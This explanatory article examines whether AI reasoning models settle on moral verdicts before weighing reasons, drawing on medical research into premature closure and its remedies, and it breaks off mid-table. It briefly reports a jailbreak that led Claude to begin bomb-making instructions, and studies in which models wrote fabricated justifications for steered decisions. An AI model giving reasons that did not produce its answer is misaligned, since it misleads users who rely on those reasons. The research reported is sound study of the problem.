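# Premature closure in AI moral reasoning: whether models settle on a verdict too early, and what helps

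## Reasoning models, moral dilemmas and the question of early judgment

Premature closure is an error in medical diagnosis in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis early and stops weighing the alternatives. Artificial intelligence (AI) models that reason in writing may make a similar error with ethical questions, settling on a verdict near the start and spending the rest of their text defending it. Whether they do, and whether this would be harmful, depends partly on how models produce text and partly on what kind of question a moral dilemma is.

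### How a reasoning model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, that developers have trained to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software then picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-word reply takes roughly 400 rounds. The model cannot delete a token, so it can only correct a mistake by adding more text, and every token it has added becomes part of the input to the next round.

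The words a model has already written can therefore influence the ones that follow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a study of how its Claude models work internally, describes a prompt that tricked the model into starting to give bomb-making instructions. The model refused only after it had completed a grammatical sentence.

A model that produces one token at a time can still represent where a line will end before writing its first word. The same researchers found candidate rhymes active inside Claude before it began a rhyming line, although they had expected it to write word by word and find the rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the internal pattern for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted the pattern for "green", it ended in "green".

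A chain of thought is text that a model writes to work through a problem in steps before its final answer, and the record of it is called a trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a chain of thought immediately answered "sugar cube" and then explained how it fit each line, although sugar is white. A system with one went through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. People worry that models reason about moral questions the way the first system did, by giving an answer and then making a case for it.

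A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write such a chain of thought before answering. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, the developers' software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method, gives the details. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, an early version called R1-Zero wrote 16 outputs, each with the reasoning first and the answer second. Each output earned a reward *r* for a correct answer and for keeping to the format. The training signal for output *i* was its reward compared with the rest of its group:

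$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs follow the format and four reach the right answer. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct output gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the four correct outputs somewhat more likely, including their reasoning. R1-Zero's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

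DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The model would earn the same reward whether it worked out the right number or guessed it and then wrote a justification. This may not matter much in hard mathematics, because a model that skips the work will usually get the number wrong. But a question about whether to break a promise has no number to check. For general requests of that kind, DeepSeek used a second model to score the finished R1's outputs. The harmlessness score covered the reasoning as well as the final summary, but the helpfulness score covered only the summary. So the training that taught R1 to write long traces doesn't ensure that its verdict on a moral question comes from the reasoning in the trace.

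### Moral dilemmas, and why people take them to chatbots

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the standard conditions for a dilemma: a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but cannot do both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's case of the borrowed weapon fails this last condition because the owner has gone out of his mind and wants it back, and protecting people from harm plainly matters more than returning property. Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student in wartime France is harder. The student felt bound to go and fight the Germans, who had killed his brother, and also bound to stay with his mother, who had no other consolation.

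Philosophers disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory would leave none. On that view, the student's problem has a right answer that the student does not know.

Researchers who test AI models mostly avoid this dispute and use "dilemma" for any case on which reasonable people could differ. *MOREBENCH* (2025) contains 1,000 such cases, with marking criteria written by moral philosophers. For 30 of the cases, experts wrote careful reasoning for one conclusion, and other experts wrote equally careful reasoning for a different one. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference between them. A sample of 30 cases could miss a modest gap, but the result is consistent with the design of the criteria, which reward good reasoning on either side. It also means that a model's verdict alone cannot show that the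 model closed too early. A doctor's wrong diagnosis often comes to light as the disease progresses, but no comparable event would reveal a wrong answer in the case of the student and his mother.

People ask chatbots such questions because they ask them about nearly everything else. About half of US adults now use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found that about 38,000 of these (6%) asked what the user should do in their own life. Ethics was one of nine categories but not among the four largest (health, career, relationships and money), which made up 76% of the total. However, a question about a job or a partner can easily involve a moral question. Some users said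 they used AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The model usually has only one party's account of the situation.

Some of these users leave much of the judgment to the AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a group of real conversations, some longer than 200 exchanges, in which people kept asking whether they were doing the right thing. The AI told them what they should and must do, and they answered "you're right" or "I'll do it".

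### One dilemma, two traces

In one invented case, Nadia's brother has dropped out of university and made her promise not to tell their father, who is still paying the brother's rent out of his retirement savings. One evening the father asks Nadia how her brother's studies are going. Should she tell him?

She ought to keep her promise, and she ought not to help deceive her father at his expense. Here is one trace a model might write:

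> Nadia gave her word, and her brother may want to break the news himself. If their father were only curious, keeping the promise would probably be right. But he is spending his retirement savings on a degree that has ended, and every month costs him more. Now that he has asked, she could hardly say nothing without lying. Her brother has had time to speak up and hasn't. The father's claim looks stronger, so she should tell him.

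And here is another:

> She should tell him. Their father is spending his retirement savings on a degree that has ended, and every month costs him more. Nadia gave her word, but that does not oblige her to help her brother live on money he is getting under false pretences. Her brother may want to break the news himself, but he has had time to. And now that their father has asked, she can hardly stay silent without lying. So she should tell him.

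The two traces reach the same verdict from nearly the same considerations. In the careful trace the verdict follows the weighing, while in the blunt one it comes first and the rest defends it. Readers can see this order in the text, but they can't tell from it whether the model had settled on its verdict before it began to write. The careful trace may come from a model whose internal state already pointed to "tell him" before the first word, so that the doubts about the promise could not have changed the verdict. The blunt trace may come from a model that put down a first guess and would have withdrawn it if the next few sentences had failed to support it.

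Some evidence suggests that reasoning models can settle on a decision before they write out any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small reasoning models that had to choose whether to call on a software tool. A simple classifier could reliably predict the choice from the models' internal numbers before the first word of reasoning. The researchers then altered those numbers to push the models towards the other choice. The strongest pushes changed the decision in about a tenth to about four fifths of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the models often wrote new reasoning that supported the new decision.

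In one example, the request was to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model explained that it could not play music. With the push, it reasoned that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response. This reasoning is poor, but a reader who saw only the trace would attribute it to confusion and could not tell that someone had biased the outcome in advance. However, choosing a tool is not a moral question, and both models are small.

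Reasoning traces are, if anything, harder to judge on moral questions than on a question like what volume to set, because a dilemma has respectable arguments for either side. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* that examining one trace at a time can't distinguish a sound reasoner from a rationalizer, since a model can plausibly justify a verdict when it would just as easily have defended the opposite. To tell the two apart, in their view, one has to change something about the case or the conversation and see what happens to the verdict. *MOREBENCH* also points out that the makers of closed commercial models tend to show users a generated summary of the trace, so users may not see the text the model wrote.

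### Four claims

The suspicion that models close too early on moral questions sounds like a single idea. It contains four claims, and they need separate evidence:

1. The verdict comes early.
2. The later reasons do not decide it.
3. The judgment is worse as a result.
4. Remedies that work on doctors work on models.

It is also uncertain when a model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could recover two large models' final answers to easy multiple-choice questions from their internal states well before the written reasoning revealed them. On hard science questions, that gap almost disappeared for one of the two models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to find the same early signal in a much smaller model. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, predictions from the model's internal states were right 29.4%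 of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Nobody can say in advance whether Nadia's case would behave like an easy question or a hard one, though it may be easy for a model trained on many stories about family secrets.

Even if a model leans towards a verdict early, its later reasoning may still decide the matter. A model might start out inclined to say that Nadia should tell her father, then think of giving her brother until Sunday to do it himself, and end up recommending that. In the tool-choice experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues, the reading taken before the first word agreed with the reading at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. That is high agreement, but it leaves room for a fair number of cases in which the signal changed along the way.

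Even if the later reasons have no effect on the verdict, the judgment may be just as good. A model has the whole of Nadia's story before it writes anything, unlike a doctor whose test results arrive over several days, and it may have taken every relevant fact into account by the first token. When Boppana and colleagues stopped their models as soon as the internal reading gave an answer with high confidence, they cut up to 80% of the text on the easy questions, and accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy can't be measured on moral questions, so a claim that early judgment does harm there needs other evidence, such as a verdict that changes when only something morally irrelevant has changed, or a consideration that the model never took up.

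Reasons that play no part in producing a verdict can also do harm by misleading the person who relies on them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among three AI advisors on everyday dilemmas. The most popular choice, at 40%, was the advisor that argued from the participant's own values but recommended the option those values counted against. These people were choosing an advisor largely for its reasons. If those reasons had no part in producing the advice, the participants were misled about its basis, which would be a serious fault in a moral advisor even if every verdict were excellent.

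Finally, even if early verdicts make a model's moral judgment worse, the doctors' remedies might not help. Where those remedies work, they send doctors back to findings they passed over. A model told to set out the case for keeping the promise will do so fluently, but it may then dismiss that case in a sentence, much as the model in the second trace about Nadia dismisses her brother's wish to break the news himself. The problem may also have a cause other than neglected alternatives. If a model favours "tell him" because the user has hinted at wanting that answer, listing more options does not remove the cause.

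## What premature closure is in medical diagnosis

Doctors usually have a diagnosis in mind within minutes of meeting a patient. They need one to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Under the definition in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), an early diagnosis becomes premature closure only when the doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives.

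Premature closure can develop slowly. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a 44-year-old man with a headache and trouble finding words. A biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and his doctors adopted this as a provisional diagnosis after consulting three kinds of specialist. Newman-Toker considers that reasonable, but over the following months the doctors came to treat the diagnosis as certain, even though repeated scans showed the lesions in his brain growing. They gave too much weight to his improvement on steroids, which also relieve the swelling around a tumour. Four months after his first visit, a second biopsy found an aggressive brain cancer.

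Stopping early can also be right. In *Clarifying the muddle*, Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) describe a rule for deciding whether a patient with a suspected heart attack should go to the coronary care unit. If the heart tracing shows a particular abnormality, the physician sends the patient there at once, without asking the remaining questions. The shortcut works because the sign is reliable. Early commitment alone is therefore weak evidence of premature closure, in a doctor or a language model.

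### One patient and four kinds of error

Premature closure is closely related to anchoring, confirmation bias and search satisficing. *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* (Mull, Reilly and Myers, 2015) describes a patient whose care can illustrate all four. She came to an emergency department with a cough, weight loss and two months of worsening breathlessness. She spoke only Spanish, and her son gave her history without an interpreter. A chest X-ray seemed to show congestion in the blood vessels of her lungs, and a blood marker associated with heart failure was high. The emergency doctor handed her over to the night team as a case of heart failure.

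Anchoring means fixing early on a prominent feature of the case and failing to adjust that first impression later. The night team's problem list gave heart failure and no alternative. An anchor is not in itself a mistake. Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2013), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, counted an early hypothesis as a bias only if the pathologist then reported findings that did not support it and still left it unchanged.

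Confirmation bias affects how a doctor weighs evidence. The team gave more weight to the blood marker and the X-ray than to the cough and breathlessness, which persisted despite treatment for heart failure, or to the weight loss, which heart failure did not explain well.

By the third day the team had settled on a diagnosis. When two junior doctors suggested that the patient might have a lung disease, the senior physician dismissed the idea, and they did not raise it again. Mull and colleagues think the other biases lead to premature closure.

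Search satisficing means ending the search after one finding and so missing a second disease or a complication. On the fourth day the patient's old records arrived and showed that she had been taking a drug that suppresses the immune system. A scan revealed countless tiny nodules in her lungs. The doctors found a large blood clot in her lungs as well, but only after she went into respiratory failure during the next procedure. She died two weeks later of tuberculosis. A doctor who stopped looking after diagnosing the tuberculosis would have missed the clot. Mull and colleagues don't describe this case as search satisficing, and the clot may have formed in hospital, where an ordering error had put her on the wrong form of a clot-preventing drug.

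These definitions are harder to separate in practice. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, had two raters look for cognitive errors in 70 simulated emergencies handled by newly qualified doctors. One of the two items used to score premature closure was a tendency to anchor on a prominent feature early in the diagnosis, which is close to the definition of anchoring. The raters found premature closure in 55 sessions (79%), and the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 sessions had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis.

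### How premature closure came to be blamed for errors

The idea draws on the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who argued in 1974 that people judge uncertain matters using mental shortcuts (heuristics) that lead to predictable errors (biases). By 1985 Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini were writing about "premature conclusions" in diagnosis, and in 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry published a list of cognitive errors for doctors to watch for.

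Graber and colleagues then tried to count the causes of 100 diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine, which they collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors had injured the patient, and 33 of the patients had died. The researchers reviewed the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. After setting aside seven cases in which nobody was at fault, they found an average of about six contributing factors per case. Errors in thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

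This is the main evidence that premature closure matters in practice, but it has a serious weakness because every case in the sample had ended in a wrong diagnosis. The sample therefore excluded cases where doctors settled early and were right, and simulations by Prakash and colleagues suggest there may be many of these. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much premature closure raises the risk of error.

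*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a more recent Swiss review of 347 hospital patients, found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them. In 40 of those cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. Again, the data don't show whether they settled on a diagnosis too early or the right disease never occurred to them.

### A distracting finding, early or late

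An experiment can do better, because the researcher controls what the doctor sees and when. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 written cases to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each case had three versions: one with a distracting finding (a prominent detail that suggests the wrong disease) at the beginning, one with it at the end, and one without it. Each student read every case once, four in each version.

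The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long people spent on each. The researchers wanted to distinguish between two explanations of how a distraction misleads people. If it makes them settle on a diagnosis early, they should read the rest faster, but if it makes them consider two competing diagnoses, they should read more slowly.

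One case concerned a 45-year-old lawyer with persistent upper abdominal pain, which he put down to stress. He had been treated for an ulcer, smoked heavily and drank a lot. The distracting detail was an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, with no recent checks. He had a swollen abdomen, a liver with an irregular surface, shrunken testicles and spider naevi (small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin), and his liver tests were abnormal. The correct diagnosis was cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver.

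A student who read about the cancer in the history could easily suspect that it had come back, and might then take the irregular liver as a sign that the cancer had spread. The spider naevi and the alcohol fit cirrhosis much better, but only a student who was still weighing other explanations would give them much weight. When the cancer was mentioned at the end, the student had already read about the liver. The graders gave one point for "cirrhosis", half a point for "liver abnormality" and nothing for "recurrent prostate cancer". They also recorded that last answer as the kind of error the distraction was expected to produce.

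The averages over all 12 cases were:

| Distracting finding | Accuracy | Errors matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

In both positions, the distraction lowered accuracy and more than doubled the errors that matched it. Students read significantly faster than normal only when the distraction came at the beginning, and they saved only about 11 seconds on a 200-word case. The time saved was largest in the physical examination, the section that held the spider naevi and the irregular liver in the lawyer's case.

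Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure and believe they are the first to have measured it directly. They admit that confirmation bias could produce the same timing, since students who read on only to check their first idea would also read faster. They also acknowledge a problem with their instructions. Students were asked to imagine a busy emergency room and told, "Try to work as quickly as possible; the first impression is often correct." They were also told not to sacrifice accuracy, but encouraging them to trust first impressions may well produce more premature closure than would occur in a normal clinic.

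The timing evidence has further weaknesses. Reading time with a late distraction did not differ significantly from normal, but it was also close to reading time with an early distraction, and the researchers report no direct test between the two. They also do not show that the students who sped up were the ones who made errors. The late distraction reduced accuracy nearly two thirds as much as the early one without reliably changing reading speed, so hurried reading cannot explain most of the loss of accuracy.

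### Norman's reply

Geoff Norman, who has studied clinical reasoning for decades, replied in the same journal with *The stories the data can tell* (Norman, 2026). He praises the experiment but offers an explanation that involves no bias. The researchers knew that the prostate cancer was a distraction, but to the student it was one more fact about the patient. A rational person who learns that a man has had cancer should think a recurrence more likely.

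Norman imagines giving the cases to a program that applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two competing diagnoses the rule can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{cirrhosis}\mid\text{findings})}{P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{findings})}=\frac{P(\text{cirrhosis})}{P(\text{cancer})}\times L_1\times L_2\times\dots\times L_n$$

Each *L* is the probability of one finding if the patient has cirrhosis, divided by its probability if the cancer has returned. This simple form assumes that the findings are independent within each disease. Suppose that everything except the operation favours cirrhosis by 8 to 1, and that the operation has an *L* of ¼. The odds fall to 2 to 1, and the probability of cirrhosis drops from 89% to 67%. These numbers are invented, but the order of multiplication makes no difference with any numbers, so the program would reach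 the same answer whether the cancer appeared on the first screen or the last.

Norman recognises that a difference between the early and late versions would count against his explanation. The students were less accurate when the distraction came early (0.11 against 0.17), but this difference was not statistically significant. Errors matching the distraction did not differ significantly either. The accuracy results are what one would expect if the students had weighed all the facts. Their faster reading fits that account less well, although a sensible person who feels fairly sure of the answer may also skim.

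His explanation also has a gap. In the invented example, the cancer history made cirrhosis less likely, but cirrhosis was still the better answer. To show that the students who chose cancer were reasoning well, Norman would need to show that the distraction made the wrong diagnosis the most probable one. He says an AI model's Bayesian analysis of the cirrhosis case confirmed his prediction, but he gives no probabilities.

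He also objects to the term "premature closure" itself, which he regards as a convenient label for the process by which someone reaches a wrong diagnosis. Saying that the woman's doctors missed her tuberculosis because of premature closure may only repeat that they settled on heart failure and were wrong. Al Essa and colleagues partly agree. They deny that premature closure is a bias and call it a consequence of doctors' confidence in a misleading first idea.

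Norman adds that reviewers can't agree on which biases a case contains. He cites a study by Laura Zwaan and colleagues, himself included, that found almost no agreement among experts in diagnostic error. The experts also reported about twice as many biases when the case ended in a wrong diagnosis, although the doctor's reasoning was the same. This is a strong reason to be cautious about the count by Graber and colleagues, who knew that every diagnosis in their sample was wrong.

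The label "premature closure" is still useful if raters can apply it without knowing how the case ended. Researchers can check whether a doctor considered an alternative or responded to a hint, even when the diagnosis was right. Premature closure then describes something the doctor did, and experiments can test whether it leads to errors.

### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

The exchange belongs to a longer dispute about why doctors get diagnoses wrong. One side follows Kahneman, who held that fast, intuitive thinking produces errors that slower, analytical thinking fails to catch. The other side, which includes Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, thinks knowledge matters most. Al Essa and colleagues lean towards this second view, despite the title of their paper, saying that distractions no longer affect doctors who know which findings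 distinguish similar diseases.

Some of the best evidence for the first side comes from a trial with a patient simulator, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021). In it, 156 medical students each examined a mannequin, voiced by a physician, with the symptoms of a heart attack. The patient said that his family doctor had sent him in. Depending on the group, the family doctor had suspected a heart attack, had suspected a blood clot in the lungs, or had only called it an emergency. Of the students given no suggested diagnosis, 92% recognised the heart attack. Of those given the wrong one, only 27% did, and 60% repeated the family doctor's mistake. Among 44 physicians who were also tested, the wrong diagnosis reduced correct answers from 95% to 65%.

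The students who heard the wrong diagnosis also questioned the patient more slowly. They asked a median of seven questions in five minutes, while the students who heard no diagnosis asked the same number in four. Among the physicians, the number of questions did not differ between groups. The students who heard the correct diagnosis asked the fewest questions, a median of five, but 94% of them were right, so asking less did harm only when the first idea was wrong.

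Compared with students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, those who overcame it had more often asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread. The two groups did not differ in knowledge. Students who had listed these features of the pain on an earlier questionnaire as typical of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them. They seem to have had the knowledge without using it, as the first side would expect.

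The questionnaire, however, did not test whether students could tell a heart attack from a clot in the lungs, the kind of knowledge Al Essa and colleagues consider protective. The physicians did much better than the students, which suggests that experience helps, although the trial was not designed to compare the two groups. Norman's argument also applies here, because a family doctor's opinion is evidence that a student has some reason to trust.

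Studies that sort errors by cause also disagree. Graber and colleagues rarely traced practising specialists' errors to a lack of knowledge. Meyer and colleagues summarise the main causes found in *Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017) as inadequate skills, inadequate knowledge and a poor grasp of the context, with premature closure in only 10% of errors. Students know less than specialists, so both findings could be correct.

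The two explanations are also compatible. In the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, the same students diagnosed cases with and without a distraction, so a difference in knowledge between groups cannot explain the fall in accuracy. But they scored only 0.27 without the distraction, which suggests that they had little knowledge to help them resist it. Spider naevi, for example, point to liver disease, and a student who doesn't know this can reread the case many times without finding a reason to doubt her first answer, that the lawyer's cancer has returned.

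## Which remedies reduce premature closure in doctors

In several remedies for premature closure, doctors review a case they have already diagnosed. In others, they are warned about faults in their thinking, slowed down, given a list of diagnoses to consider, or taught to tell similar diseases apart. Researchers have tested all of these remedies in controlled experiments, mostly on students and residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty). They rarely measured premature closure itself. Usually they counted correct diagnoses, or how often doctors gave a wrong diagnosis that the researchers had made tempting. A remedy may therefore improve those scores without helping doctors keep alternatives open.

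### Structured reflection

In structured reflection, a doctor writes down a first diagnosis and then examines it on paper. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the procedure, which Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues developed:

1. Read the case and give the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings one would expect but which are missing.
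3. Think of alternative diagnoses and make the same three lists for each.

*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) used a fuller version in which doctors also rated how likely each diagnosis was and marked the findings that fit only one diagnosis.

The lawyer with the irregular liver shows what this can achieve. Suppose a student's first answer is that his prostate cancer has returned. Her lists might look like this:

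| Diagnosis | For | Against | Expected but missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer has returned | Operation five years ago, no recent checks, irregular liver | Spider naevi | Bone pain (this cancer usually spreads to bone first) |
| Cirrhosis | Heavy drinking, spider naevi, shrunken testicles, irregular liver, swollen ankles | Nothing clear | Enlarged spleen |
| Another ulcer | Upper abdominal pain, earlier ulcer, heavy smoking, anaemia | Irregular liver, abnormal liver tests | Black stools |

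The irregular liver supports both cancer and cirrhosis, so it does little to distinguish them. The drinking and the spider naevi support only cirrhosis. The exercise depends on her knowing which diagnosis the spider naevi support.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede's group tested the procedure on 36 residents in Rotterdam. Availability bias is the tendency to think a diagnosis likely because it comes easily to mind, for instance because a recent patient had it. The residents first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause. Finally, they reconsidered those four using structured reflection.

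The resemblance misled the second-year residents, who scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. Reflection raised their look-alike score to 2.03. The first-year residents showed no such bias, since they did better on the look-alike cases than on the others, but their score also rose after reflection, from 2.03 to 2.31. Reflection therefore seems to have helped residents whether or not the earlier cases had misled them. But the experiment had no group that looked at the four cases again without reflecting, so some of the gain may have come from the second look.

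*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019), a review of 44 studies with 4,380 participants, gives the best overall estimate of how much guided reflection helps. The pooled effect size was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If that figure is in standard deviations, as is usual, a typical doctor who reflects would do better than about 65% of doctors who do not. The studies of other remedies had too many flaws for the reviewers to pool.

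Results for students are less consistent. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tested 186 students and found that neither a short nor a long version of reflection led to more accurate diagnoses than first impressions. But *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* reports that reflection made students more accurate at diagnosing skin conditions, although their confidence hardly changed and matched their accuracy no better than before. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe an experiment in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases and students less accurate. They suggest that reflection may help only people who have enough background knowledge.

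Reflection can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Let *p* be the share of first diagnoses that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that doctors correct on reflection, and *s* the share of right ones that they spoil. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = c(1-p) - s\,p$$

Suppose that when doctors reflect on their diagnoses, they correct 25% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. If they start with 39% right, as the second-year residents did on the look-alike cases, accuracy rises by about 11 percentage points. If they start with 90% right, it falls by 6.5 points. At these invented rates, reflection lowers accuracy when more than about 71% of first answers are correct.

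Researchers tend to choose difficult cases, because doctors make few errors on easy ones. The trials therefore test reflection where it can help most. A doctor who reflected on every sore throat might benefit less than the pooled figure suggests, or even do worse. For difficult cases and doctors with some training, structured reflection still has the best evidence of any remedy that doctors can use on their own.

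### Warnings about bias

Pat Croskerry, who drew up the 2003 list of cognitive errors, proposed teaching doctors about biases while they are still novices. They would learn to recognize situations where a particular error is likely and make themselves take a step to prevent it, which he called a cognitive forcing strategy. For example, a doctor who spots a fracture on an X-ray of a hand would always look for a second one.

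In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) tested bias training with 191 final-year medical students in Canada. A group of 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases, search satisficing and availability bias, with practice cases and feedback. The other 46 had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, all the students took a computer-based exam that included six test cases.

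Two of the cases had a second diagnosis, such as a dislocated finger alongside a fracture in the hand. In the trained group, 52% of students looked for it, compared with 48% of the others. In two more cases, a common diagnosis could hide the correct, uncommon one, which 45% of each group found. The last two cases had no second diagnosis, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named one anyway. None of these differences was significant.

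Nearly all the students found the first diagnosis in the cases that contained two. They had trouble telling whether there was anything more to find, and a rule to keep looking doesn't teach them to recognise a dislocated finger on an X-ray. The trial has weaknesses, though. The researchers assigned whole rotations of students to the seminar or to private study without randomising them. They also had so few untrained students that they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points, so they could have missed a small benefit.

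*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) found no significant benefit from a reminder given at the moment of diagnosis, when it might work better than a seminar weeks earlier. The reminder was based on the word SLOW. After each case, participants had to ask themselves whether they were sure, what they should look at or might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst-case scenario was. Those who used it solved an average of 2.8 of ten online cases, compared with 3.1 for those who did not.

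This randomised trial was weak. The researchers needed about 168 participants, but only 76 of the 300 they recruited gave usable answers. The tool did not even slow people down significantly, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through the questions. The researchers also interviewed 20 doctors and students who thought aloud as they worked. Most framed the problem as soon as they recognised a pattern, and they rarely changed their answers, though they did so slightly more often with the tool. They also liked using the tool, but that is poor evidence that it works.

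Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a paper on teaching junior emergency doctors, concludes that the research is mixed but tends to favour teaching doctors about biases. The studies behind that judgment measured different outcomes. In several of the studies that Hartigan and colleagues review, the benefit was that doctors knew more about biases or felt better able to spot them. They also cite one trial in which trained mental health professionals made fewer errors diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, perhaps because the training focused on that one diagnosis. In his 2026 commentary, Norman finds little evidence that learning to recognise biases reduces errors, and the controlled trials mostly support him.

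### Slowing down

Telling doctors to take their time, a remedy that assumes they close too early because they are in a hurry, made almost no difference to accuracy in one study. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 cases to 204 second-year residents who had just taken a national examination. They asked the 2010 cohort to be as quick as possible without making mistakes and the 2011 cohort to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick cohort spent 69 seconds on each case and was 44.5% accurate, while the careful cohort spent 89 seconds and was 45.0% accurate.

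The two groups came from different years, so the comparison was not randomised, but it was fairly large, and the extra time made almost no difference. In both cohorts, residents spent 17 seconds longer on average on the cases they got wrong. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found the same pattern in 117 residents, who took 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over incorrect ones. People take longer over cases they find hard and get more of those wrong, so this pattern does not mean that thinking longer causes mistakes.

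Extra time may not help someone much if they already feel sure. A student who has decided that the lawyer's cancer is back can spend another 20 seconds on the case without considering another diagnosis.

### Alternatives from outside

Someone else could instead suggest alternative diagnoses to the doctor. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to three groups. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness by asking a researcher questions over the phone. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had ovarian cancer, which resembles irritable bowel syndrome.

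The first group worked unaided. The second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking anything, and the list stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. It contained 17 diagnoses on average and always included the right one. GPs in the third group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

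The unaided GPs were right in 63% of cases, those with an early list in 69% and those with a late list in 65%. Only the early list gave a statistically significant improvement over working unaided. Kostopoulou and colleagues calculate that it would prevent about one error for every 17 patients of this kind (confidence interval 9 to 146). They report no direct test of early against late, and the difference between those two groups is small enough that it could be chance. GPs who saw the early list asked no more questions than the others, so the list probably affected how they interpreted the answers.

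These lists always contained the right diagnosis, which no real list can guarantee. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, examined what happens when the right diagnosis is missing. Ninety medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated emergency patients who were short of breath. Some students received no help. Some had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. Others did the same but also received a checklist of 17 diagnoses, which they knew might not include the right one. The checklist included it for half of their cases.

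| Help given | Right final diagnosis | Right diagnosis on student's own list | Confidence (10 to 100) | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
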